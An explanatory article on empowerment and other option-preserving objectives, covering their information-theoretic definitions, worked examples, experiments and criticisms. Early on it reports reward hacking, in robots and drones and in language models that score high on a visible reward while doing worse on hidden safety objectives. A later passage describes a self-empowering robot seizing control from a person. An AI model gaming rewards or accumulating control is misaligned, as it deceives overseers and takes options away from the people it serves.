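# Empowerment and other future-preserving objectives as goals for agents and civilisations

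## What does it mean to make keeping options open a goal?

Some researchers propose that an agent should try to keep or widen its influence over the future instead of aiming at any particular outcome. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. The best-known measure of such influence is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its own future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Related proposals now cover the long-run future of civilisation and machines that assist people.

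### The trouble with hand-written goals

The usual way to make a machine behave usefully is to define a score for it to maximise. This score is called a reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a fitness function in simulated evolution, and a utility function in some other fields. Klyubin and colleagues started from the problem that someone has to design and adjust the function for each new task and each new body, and a function designed for one seldom suits another.

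The function may also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns to earn reward by triggering a sensor without completing its task, and a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such failures into those where the reward ranks the wrong behaviour highest and those where a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. More capable systems have the same problem. In tests reported in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading language models scored high on the visible reward but did worse on safety objectives hidden from them, and training directly on the visible reward could widen the gap.

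One response is to look for something that is worth having whatever the goal turns out to be. For example, if a designer sets the goal "keep the lamp on" for a room, this helps a person who wants to read but not one who wants to sleep. Making sure the light switch works helps both, and the designer doesn't need to know which of them is in the room.

People seem to reason this way about many possessions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and without comparing all the ways their lives might go with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that such preferences, like the preference for being rich, healthy and free, are all preferences for being prepared.

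Political philosophy has a close parallel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes how John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own values or place in society. Rawls argued that they can still choose because they know they need certain "primary goods" to pursue their purposes, whatever those are. These goods include basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, money, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. Rawls based the list on a view of what free and equal persons need. Empowerment replaces the list with a single number computed from how actions affect the world, which makes it far more general but leaves out Rawls's judgement about what people need.

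### "All else being equal"

The 2005 argument starts in biology. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and populations are small compared with the number of things an animal might do, so populations adapt slowly if death is their only feedback. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv hypothesised that organisms might do better with a more immediate signal, one that an individual could work out from its own surroundings and that would apply to every species.

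Familiar signals are too specific to guide every kind of agent. A bacterium that feeds on sugar can follow the sugar concentration around it, a chimpanzee can seek status in its group, and a person can watch a bank balance, but none of these signals would be useful to the other two. On this account, an increase in any of them gives the agent more options. More sugar lets the bacterium survive longer, with more chances to move to new places and reproduce. Higher status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money makes more activities possible for the person. Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

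These examples illustrate the idea more than they support it. Sugar is food, so a bacterium would follow it whether it was trying to keep its options open or only to survive. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that research up to 2013 gave no conclusive argument for the hypothesis that organisms without specific goals behave as if they were maximising empowerment.

The phrase "all else being equal" in the first paper's title makes keeping options open a tie-breaker, a way to choose when no stronger reason applies. *Keep Your Options Open*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), offers empowerment as a guide where more specific drives have not yet formed, and as something that might modulate existing drives. Othello shows why "all else being equal" matters. Mobility helps in the middle of the game, but the game ends when neither player can move, and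 the player with more discs wins, so someone who pursued mobility throughout would end up pursuing the wrong goal. Salge and colleagues note that if the outcome a designer wants is not itself a state with many options, an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek it out.

If empowerment is an agent's *only* goal, the qualification "other things being equal" no longer applies, because the agent has no other goals to hold equal. Much of the disagreement about these objectives is about the move from using them as tie-breakers to making one of them the sole aim.

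### Counting options in bits

The number of actions available to an agent is a poor guide to how many options it has. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all lead to the same perceived result, while an agent that can reliably bring about two distinguishable results has two futures to choose from. They took their measure of control from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication.

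At each time step, the person in the room observes the lamp and then chooses an action, switch up or switch down. The *state* is a full description of the agent's world at one moment, as the model in use represents it. This model records only whether the lamp is on or off, so it has two states. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always up" and "toss a coin" are both policies. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that a measure covers.

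*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about something before one looks, in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, which gives one bit for two possibilities and three bits for eight. The general formula weights each possibility by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A lamp that is on nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" is usually right.

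*Mutual information* is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable tells about another. For an action A and the lamp L that follows it, the formula is

I(A; L) = H(L) − H(L | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about the lamp. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the position of the switch. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin to set the switch. Four kinds of wiring then give these values:

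| Wiring | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty left after seeing the switch | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch works | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The lamp is dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp goes on or off at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The lamp obeys nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The random lamp shows why the formula needs both terms. Its future is as varied as the working lamp's, but the person has no influence over it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise interprets a high first term to mean that the agent can reach a diverse set of next states, and a low second term to mean that its actions have predictable outcomes.

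Mutual information also depends on what the person does. If the person never touches the switch, its position tells an observer nothing new, and the mutual information is zero even though the wiring is perfect. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence. It is the most mutual information a channel can carry, over all ways of choosing its input:

C = max I(A; L), taken over all probabilities of the actions

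In Shannon's setting, a signal was sent through a channel such as a telephone line. Here the person's actions are the signal sent, the wiring is the channel, and the lamp's state is the signal received. The capacity is one bit for the working switch, 0.53 bits for the unreliable one, and zero for the dead and random lamps. These values don't depend on who is in the room or what their habits are.

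Capacity therefore measures what an agent *could* do, so a person can have plenty of it while sitting still. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between being in control and exerting control. A hiker who stays at the summit, with every trail open, is in control, while one who sets off down a chosen trail exerts control but gives up the view of the others. "Keep your options open" could recommend either behaviour, depending on which quantity one means.

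Capacity also depends on the horizon. If the lamp is an old fluorescent tube that lights two steps after the switch goes up, then for a person who sees only whether the tube is lit, the switch has a capacity of zero at a horizon of one step and one bit at a horizon of two. Klyubin and colleagues describe the horizon as the foresight of the measure, and options beyond it do not count, however valuable they are.

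### Whose options?

Three quite different proposals share the slogan.

In the original version of this goal, an agent maximises its own options. Researchers have mainly wanted this to produce sensible behaviour in an animal model or a robot that has no task.

A machine could instead maximise the options of the people around it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) design such an objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their machine tries to leave people able to attain a wide range of possible goals, without knowing or guessing what they currently want.

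The proposal for a whole civilisation is to protect its influence on the far future. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, recommends delaying events that might force civilisation onto one trajectory. One of its examples is preventing an autocracy after AI reaches general human-level abilities. Nobody computes a channel capacity here, and it is not obvious what the channel would be.

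The first two proposals lead to different behaviour when a household robot shares the room with the lamp. A robot that maximises its own options has reason to gain control of the lamp, and if it can always override the switch, the person's capacity falls from one bit to zero. A robot that maximises the person's options mends the switch and leaves it alone. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the results for the person are opposite, so evidence that an agent behaves cleverly when it pursues its own empowerment is not evidence that it would be good for the people around it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) justifies measuring power as a way to recognise an AI system that is amassing it and to notice when people are losing it.

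Most of the people for whom a civilisation would keep options open have not been born. They may not want the options it preserves, and they cannot object to its choices.

### Preserving options and increasing them

Each proposal has a cautious and an ambitious form. The cautious form only preserves the options that already exist, for example by not breaking the light switch. An agent with the ambitious goal would also add options. It might replace the switch with a dimmer that has eight settings, which raises the capacity from one bit to three, and then put lamps in the other rooms.

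The goal of preserving options needs a baseline, some earlier or default condition to compare with, and an agent can often meet it by doing nothing. Safety researchers have used this goal in impact measures, which penalise an agent for removing options that existed before it acted. If the goal is instead to increase options, no baseline is needed and there is no natural stopping point, since a higher score is always better.

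The case for preserving options is easier to make. A forum essay, *an informational preservation framework for decision making 1*, takes as its axiom that when people are radically uncertain about the value of different futures, "preserving possibilities weakly dominates eliminating them". Weak dominance means that one choice is never worse than another and sometimes better. That holds for the light switch if keeping it costs nothing. It fails if the switch needs expensive repairs or faulty wiring makes a fire possible. The axiom by itself also gives no reason to close off an option to do something terrible.

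### Two objections

Critics object that criteria such as "keep options open" do not specify which options count. In the example of the dead lamp, the switch has a capacity of zero if the state records only the lamp. If the state also records the position of the switch, the capacity is one bit, because the person can still put the switch up or down. Someone looking only at that number could not tell that the lamp is dead.

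Klyubin and colleagues noticed this in 2005. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if only the page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. They chose to count whatever the agent perceives. That settles the matter by definition, but it does not help with the lamp, since a person can feel the switch move. Later researchers have had to choose for themselves what to count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the survival game Crafter. They warn that without such a choice, an agent may gain empowerment by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. They counted only the agent's inventory, and left out health and hunger so that an ability to damage its own health would not count as control. This choice is sensible, but it is the kind of case-by-case design that the 2005 papers hoped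 to avoid.

The formula also contains no goals, which is a deeper form of underspecification than the choice of variables. Heitzig and Potham argue that a measure of power should reflect whether people can get what they want, and channel capacity does not. A panel that can set the lamp to any of a thousand equally useful shades of dim blue has a capacity of nearly ten bits, but someone who wants to read would rather have the one-bit switch.

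The other objection is that these criteria favour growth over everything else people value. Klyubin and colleagues advise anyone who does not know what to do to pursue status, power, money and control. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for the undecided, but it leaves out a great deal as a complete account of what to aim for, since many things people care about involve giving options up. A parent who tapes a light switch in place so that a child can sleep with the light on deliberately gives up a bit of capacity, as does anyone who makes a promise and means to keep it.

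In Crafter, the agents of Ji and colleagues gathered resources, made tools and built houses at night when enemies appeared, although their objective mentioned none of these things. The gathering is less surprising because the objective depended on the inventory, but the theory predicts the behaviour, and in a game it seems sensible. The same tendency is worrying in an agent that shares its resources with others and has no limit on how much it seeks. A rule that only preserves options is less prone to this, because a house with a working switch already satisfies it. Someone must still decide which existing options the rule protects.

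## How is empowerment defined and measured?

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the state or observation that follows them. One press is enough to work a lamp, but most agents need several steps to make much difference. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined the measure for sequences of actions:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ; Sₙ), over all probabilities of the action sequences

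The agent starts in state s and takes n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, where n is the horizon. Sₙ is the state or sensor reading after the last action, and I is the mutual information between the action sequence and Sₙ. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible sequences. A robot with five possible actions and a horizon of five has 5⁵ = 3,125 such sequences.

### Why take the maximum?

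Written out in full, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

where a is a whole sequence, s′ is a possible result, and the sum runs over all pairs of the two. The probability that a leads to s′, written p(s′ | a), depends on the agent's body and surroundings. The probability that the agent chooses a, written p(a), depends on its habits, which the maximum removes from the measure. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues compared this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

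Treating the actions as free choices also separates influence from mere correlation. If someone turns on a lamp at dusk every day, the switch correlates strongly with the street lights outside but has no influence over them. Klyubin and colleagues assume that a random source, unconnected to anything else, picks the actions, so any correlation between the actions and a later state must come from the actions.

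The probabilities that give the maximum are used only to score the state s. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent guided by empowerment does not act on them. It calculates the score of each state it could move to and moves toward one with a high score.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, the formula reduces to a count. Anyone who knows the actions knows the result, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the result. This is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. This gives

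Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable in n steps)

so each extra bit means twice as many reachable states.

Suppose a robot on a floor of square cells can move north, south, east or west or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. On an open floor it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, a formula that Klyubin and colleagues used in their first experiment. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. If it starts beside a long wall it can reach 36 cells (5.17 bits), and from the corner of a large room only 21 (4.39 bits), so a robot that maximises empowerment would stay away from the walls.

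Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, it grows more slowly than the number of states an agent can reach. Doubling the horizon from five steps to ten raises the number of reachable cells on an open floor from 61 to 221, but raises empowerment only from 5.93 to 7.79 bits.

### Actions that sometimes fail

When outcomes are partly random, counting reachable states overstates the agent's influence. The unreliable light switch, which does the opposite of what the person wants 10% of the time, can still produce both states of the lamp. Its capacity, which the person reaches by using both positions equally often, is only one bit minus the uncertainty about whether the switch failed:

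C = 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits

The capacity depends on how the switch fails as well as how often. If the lamp flashed red whenever the switch failed, the capacity would be 0.9 bits, because nine presses in ten would get through and the person would know which ones had not.

Using both positions equally often is not always best. Suppose "down" always turns the lamp off but "up" turns it on only half the time. Tossing a coin to set this switch gives 0.311 bits. Choosing "up" two times in five gives 0.322 bits, which is the capacity. For larger problems, researchers find the best probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

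A fractional capacity is harder to interpret as a number of options because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, capacity describes what is possible over many uses of a channel. With a suitable code, a thousand presses of the unreliable switch, which works nine times in ten, could carry about 531 bits with very few errors. Someone who needs the light only once cannot use a code, and still faces a one in ten chance that the switch fails.

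### The final state or the whole path

Klyubin and colleagues measured only the final sensor reading, for simplicity, and noted that the whole sequence of readings could be used instead. The two methods can give different values. For example, a stairwell light might turn itself off two minutes after someone presses the button. If the button can be pressed only at the start of a five-minute horizon, the light is always off at the end, so empowerment measured from the final reading is zero. Measured from the whole sequence, it is one bit, because the light either came on or did not.

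For the robot on the open floor, each of the 3,125 sequences traces a different path, so its empowerment over whole paths is 11.61 bits instead of 5.93. In the corner, moving into a wall looks the same as staying still, so there are only 751 different paths, or 9.55 bits. About half of the bits on the open floor come from different ways of reaching the same cell, which matter only if the route does, as on a walk but not in a parcel delivery.

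Researchers still use both versions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) first defines empowerment in terms of the final state, then adds that an agent need not care about all of that state, so the measure can be limited to the part the agent senses.

### The state of the world or the agent's view of it

In their first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open floor and calculated five-step empowerment for every cell around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether the agent could perceive it.

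| | The box is fixed | The agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent perceives the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |
| The agent does not perceive the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent next to it can reach 58 cells in five steps instead of 61. Perceiving the box doesn't change the agent's empowerment, because the agent can't move it. If the agent can push the box, two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the agent can perceive the difference, the box raises its empowerment by up to 1.86 bits, as much as extending the horizon from five steps to ten on an empty floor. An agent that can't perceive the box has the same empowerment as it would with no box, even though it still pushes the box around.

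The difference between the last two cases is influence that the agent has but cannot detect. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) gives a general limit on this difference. The capacity from actions to the state can exceed the capacity from actions to the observation by at most the uncertainty about the state that can remain after the observation. The capacity to the observation can also be the larger of the two. For example, a sensor may record which buttons the agent pressed even though the choice of button makes no difference to the rest of the world.

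Klyubin and colleagues counted only the effects the agent perceives because they wanted a signal that an animal could use, and an animal cannot use influence it never notices. This choice is less suitable for judging a machine's effects on people, because a robot can break things without its sensors registering the damage.

### Agents that react

The original definition of empowerment assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance, which engineers call *open-loop* control. People usually watch what happens and adjust, which is *closed-loop* control. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of ten rooms at random, and the lamp in each room works only with that room's key. If the robot must choose a key before it sees the room, it has a one in ten chance of choosing the right one, and the capacity is 0.47 bits. If it can see the room first, it can control whether the lamp goes on, and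 the capacity rises to 1 bit.

Ordinary mutual information gives misleading results for agents that react to the world, because it also counts the world's influence on the agent. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sequences of coin flips, which can be adapted to a lamp. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the lamp comes on each evening for five evenings. From the second evening onwards, a person sets a disconnected switch to match what the lamp did the evening before. The switch positions and the lamp then share four bits of mutual information, although the switch has no effect on the lamp.

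*Directed information* counts only the flow from actions to results. James Massey gave it its present form in 1990:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁ … Sᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i = 1 to n

Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the latest state, given the earlier states. For the disconnected switch, every term is zero because the lamp's next state is random whatever the person has done. Directed information is never greater than mutual information, and the two are equal when the agent does not react to what it observes.

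Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to define empowerment for agents that react to their observations. Empowerment is then the maximum directed information over reactive policies, rather than the maximum mutual information over fixed action sequences. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) made the same extension. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents directed information as the step between Klyubin's definition and the most general current one, which Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) gave in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Their version lets the researcher choose separate time windows for actions and observations, so it can measure how actions in one period affect observations in a later one.

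Abel and colleagues also study how information flows from an agent's observations to its actions. They define the agent's *plasticity* as the maximum directed information in this direction, and show that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. The directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between actions and observations. They prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity can conflict, because a limited set of signals can carry only so much information.

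Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure a person's empowerment using both reactive behaviour and whole paths, because people see the results of their actions as they go. Their measure is never smaller than the original or the other measures of influence discussed here, since a fixed sequence of actions is one of the policies open to a reactive agent and the final state is part of the path.

Reacting makes no difference in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because the agent can predict everything it will see. It also adds nothing to the capacity of the unreliable switch, which is equally likely to fail at every press, whatever happened before. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected reacting to matter little in most scenarios and to make the calculation much harder. But in the ten rooms, where chance events change what each action does, reacting can more than double an agent's empowerment.

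### Potential and effective empowerment

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues distinguish *potential empowerment*, which is the channel capacity, from *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between an agent's choices and the future under the agent's actual behaviour.

Suppose three robots stand on the open floor with a horizon of five steps. Each has a potential empowerment of 5.93 bits. The first always presses the same key, so an observer who learns its choices learns nothing about where it will end up, and its effective empowerment is zero. The second presses keys at random. It often ends near its starting point, so its effective empowerment is only 5.07 bits. The third chooses its sequences so that it is equally likely to end in any of the 61 cells it can reach, and its effective empowerment is the full 5.93 bits. No behaviour can exceed this, because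 potential empowerment is the maximum over all behaviours.

Effective empowerment is therefore a poor measure of whether someone is in control. A person who turns the lamp on every evening has an effective empowerment of zero, even though the lamp does what they want. A record of these evenings would look the same if the switch were stuck. By contrast, the robot that presses keys at random has high effective empowerment, even though it isn't trying to achieve anything.

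Ji and colleagues define effective and potential empowerment for agents that react to what they observe. They replace the sequence of actions with a *skill*, a reactive policy that the agent selects at the start, such as "go to the north wall". Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the choice of skill and a future state when the agent chooses each of its skills with equal probability. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve. The future state is sampled at a random time, with earlier times more likely, instead of after a fixed number of steps. According to Ji and colleagues, much of the research on learning skills mentions empowerment but maximises only effective empowerment.

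### The experiments of 2005 to 2008

Klyubin and colleagues then tested a maze of 100 cells, in which an agent could move one cell at a time and sense its position. They calculated empowerment for every cell at horizons of one, two, five and ten steps. At one step, the values ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to each cell. At ten steps, they ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the cells with high values mostly had a short average distance to the rest of the maze.

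This suggested that an agent could find a central position from local information, without knowing the whole maze. But the maze had only 100 cells, and an agent in the best cell could reach 85 of them within ten steps (6.41 bits), so the "local" information covered most of the maze. Salge and colleagues later noted that nobody had established when the relationship holds in general, and that it fails when something important lies beyond the horizon.

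A second set of experiments used empowerment to design an agent's body. The agent lived on a grid containing a source whose signal weakened with distance. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and reported which point had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the layout of these points and kept those layouts with the highest four-step empowerment, after subtracting a small penalty for each point.

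Close to the source, the points formed a cluster from which the agent could tell roughly where it was. The best layouts there reached 4.32 bits, the limit for a sensor with 20 possible readings. Far from the source, the points formed an arc that indicated only its direction, and empowerment fell to 2.81 bits at the most distant position tested in 2005. Neither type of sensor had been programmed into the algorithm. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues moved the starting position outwards one cell at a time and found that the best layout changed abruptly from a cluster to an arc at about 12 cells.

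They also kept the sensor fixed and evolved the agent's movements. Many different sets of movements did equally well, so empowerment gave much less guidance about how the agent should move than about what it should sense.

The 2008 paper also applied empowerment to a standard control problem, balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and empowerment measured its influence on the pole's angle after ten pushes. Empowerment was highest near the upright position and fell to zero once the pole leaned too far for any sequence of pushes to affect where it ended up. A controller that always chose the push leading to the highest empowerment kept the pole balanced without being given that goal.

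Some positions in which the pole leaned but was swinging back towards vertical scored 0.07 bits higher than the upright one, but the agent could not reach them by its own actions. The result also depended on measuring only the pole's angle. If the sensor had also measured the cart's position, empowerment would have stayed above zero after the pole fell, because the agent could still push the cart.

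The only experiment with a physical robot used AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot lay on a desk and tilted its head at random every two seconds while an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front. The researchers sometimes placed a book there, which changed how each tilt affected the sensor. They then evolved a simple two-state memory to raise the robot's empowerment. The states of the best memories closely matched whether the book was there, although the algorithm's only information about the book came from the robot's own actions and sensor readings.

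These experiments show that maximising empowerment can pick out positions, sensors and behaviour that people find sensible. They give little evidence that animals or evolution maximise empowerment, since the researchers built it into the calculations. The researchers could also return the simulated agent to any state and try every sequence of actions, which an animal cannot do.

### What the designer must still choose

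Klyubin and colleagues emphasise that they defined empowerment in the same way in all these experiments. But calculating it requires choosing the sensors, actions, horizon and model of how the world works, and these choices can change which state is best.

Suppose the robot on the floor of square cells could start in the open, in the corner of a large room, or in the middle of a sealed closet of three by three cells. Its position sensor could also be replaced with a touch sensor, which reports only which walls border its cell. Its empowerment in bits would be:

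| Starting place | Position sensor, one step | Position sensor, five steps | Touch sensor, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.32 | 5.93 | 0 |
| Corner of a large room | 1.58 | 4.39 | 2 |
| Middle of the closet | 2.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

With a position sensor and a horizon of five steps, empowerment is highest on the open floor and lowest in the closet. With a touch sensor, this order is exactly reversed, because the robot touches nothing wherever it goes on the open floor, while each of the nine cells in the closet gives a different reading. A robot that maximised empowerment measured by touch would therefore choose the locked closet over the open floor.

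Shortening the horizon also changes the ranking. At one step the closet is as good as the open floor and better than the corner, because its walls do not yet restrict the robot. At five steps the corner is better than the closet. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator chasing its prey, which uses time and energy and so reduces the predator's options in the short run, but a meal increases them later. Whether the chase increases the predator's empowerment therefore depends on the horizon.

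A longer horizon can make empowerment less informative. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach every cell from every other, so empowerment would be the same everywhere and could not guide the agent. The same happens if the agent's sensor records every action it has taken, because then every sequence gives a different result wherever the agent starts. More powerful actions can also remove the differences between positions. When Klyubin and colleagues let the agent near the signal source make longer jumps, its empowerment reached the four-bit limit of its sensor at all six positions they tested. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one place to another.

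The designer also decides how finely to divide the actions and sensor readings. In the AIBO experiment, the researchers sorted the head tilts and the distances into 2 to 15 categories each. The empowerment calculated from the same recording ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on the numbers of categories.

Finally, an agent that calculates its own empowerment relies on its model of the world, which may be wrong. In the box experiment, an agent that perceives the box will move towards it if it believes it can push the box, and will keep away if it believes the box is fixed.

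An agent's uncertainty about its present state also lowers its empowerment. Capdepuy describes an agent on a line of three cells that can move left, move right or stay. At either end it can reach two cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is one bit. If it knows it is at an end but not which one, its one-step empowerment falls to 0.58 bits, although it can still reach two cells.

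## How do other measures of an open future differ from empowerment?

Empowerment measures only the part of the future that an agent can influence. Some other measures count everything that might happen, whether or not the agent can influence it. Others count how many existing options an agent destroys.

Two rooms show how the measures differ. In one, a motor rolls a die once a minute inside a sealed glass case. The other has a lamp with a working two-way switch. The die has six possible results and the lamp only two, but nobody can influence the die, so the first room has a one-step empowerment of zero bits and the second has one bit. Someone who wanted to keep their options open would presumably choose the switch, but some of the rival measures favour the die.

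### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that adaptive behaviour might come from a physical tendency towards states with many possible futures. They measured this with *causal path entropy*, the entropy of the paths a system could take from its present state x₀ within a horizon τ:

S(x₀, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀)

The sum runs over all paths of length τ (for continuous motion it becomes an integral), and Boltzmann's constant k converts the result into physical units. A *causal entropic force* pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises most steeply:

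F = T ∇S

The factor T sets the strength of the push.

Wissner-Gross and Freer gave their systems more than one possible future by randomly jolting the moving parts at short intervals, as the molecules of a warm gas would. The force is an average over the directions of the possible first jolts, weighted towards those that lead to more diverse later paths. It disappears in a fully deterministic world, where each state has only one future. Empowerment avoids this problem because it treats the agent's actions as free choices.

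The two measures can agree when an agent's own random moves are the only source of chance. For example, when the robot on the open floor presses its five keys at random, its path entropy is 11.61 bits, the same as its empowerment over whole paths. The measures differ when chance enters from elsewhere. Over ten minutes, the die has a path entropy of 25.8 bits, while a lamp whose switch someone sets by tossing a coin every minute has 10 bits. Path entropy therefore ranks the die room well above the switch room, even though no one can control the die.

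Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, although the force acted only on the cart. The upright position leaves the most paths open because the pole can easily fall from there to any other angle. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole would take to swing through half a circle.

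The third simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc lay out of reach inside a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first so that the large disc could push it around. In the fourth simulation, two discs in separate compartments could each reach one end of a string, and pulling both ends at the same time would bring a third disc within reach. The two discs lined up and pulled in time with each other, although the force acted on each independently.

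Wissner-Gross described the idea to Inside Science, a news service, as "a grand unified theory of intelligence". The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed in *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (*The New Yorker*, 2013), arguing that the examples were hand-picked. An ape offered grapes or cucumbers takes the grapes rather than waiting to keep both options open, and people who marry deliberately restrict their options. They argued that the theory could cover such cases only by redefining what counts as an option each time. They also pointed out that the tool-use result depended on the set-up, in which the "ape" had the most options once it could touch the "food". A commenter on the forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* similarly complained that one could run such a simulation first and then label the discs to suit wherever they ended up.

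The science writer Philip Ball initially defended the work. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) accepted much of the criticism of the public claims after watching a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, but he still thought physicists could usefully explore what would happen under an invented law. He considered the paper itself modest. That is fair to most of it, though its abstract does suggest a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour.

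A more technical objection is that the formula may not produce the force at all. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, showed that when each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties at its steps. If the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right has a ten-step path entropy of ten bits from every starting point. Because path entropy is the same everywhere, the force is zero.

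Walls can change this if they make different moves have the same result. A robot that presses its five keys at random has 2.32 bits of uncertainty about its next cell on the open floor, but only 1.37 bits in a corner, because three of the keys leave it where it is. But the walls in the 2013 simulations were elastic, so the particle bounced off them and different jolts still gave different paths. Kappen concluded that the formula could not explain the behaviour of the particle or the pole. The tool-use and cooperation results might have an explanation if the calculation left out some of the motion, but the original paper doesn't mention this condition. Taking ever shorter time steps doesn't fix the formula either, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. One can replace the entropy with a comparison between the system and some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify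 a reference motion.

### The maximum occupancy principle

A later proposal also rewards varied paths, but it separates the variety in an agent's actions from the variety in their results. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call it the *maximum occupancy principle*. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

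V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

where E is the average over possible futures and the sum runs over all later time steps t. H(A | sₜ) measures how unpredictably the agent acts in its current state, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) measures how uncertain the next state remains once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set the importance of each. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that only an entropy of this kind meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the value of a path is the sum of the values of its parts.

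The maximum occupancy principle differs most sharply from empowerment in its second term. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, whereas the principle adds it, multiplied by β. Chance raises the score when β is positive and has no direct effect when β is zero.

Suppose an agent must choose one of the two rooms and stay there. In the die room it can only watch, so it scores 2.58β bits per step. In the switch room it scores α bits per step by setting the switch at random, with no further gain because the switch fully determines the lamp's state. The agent therefore prefers the die room whenever β is more than about 0.39 times α.

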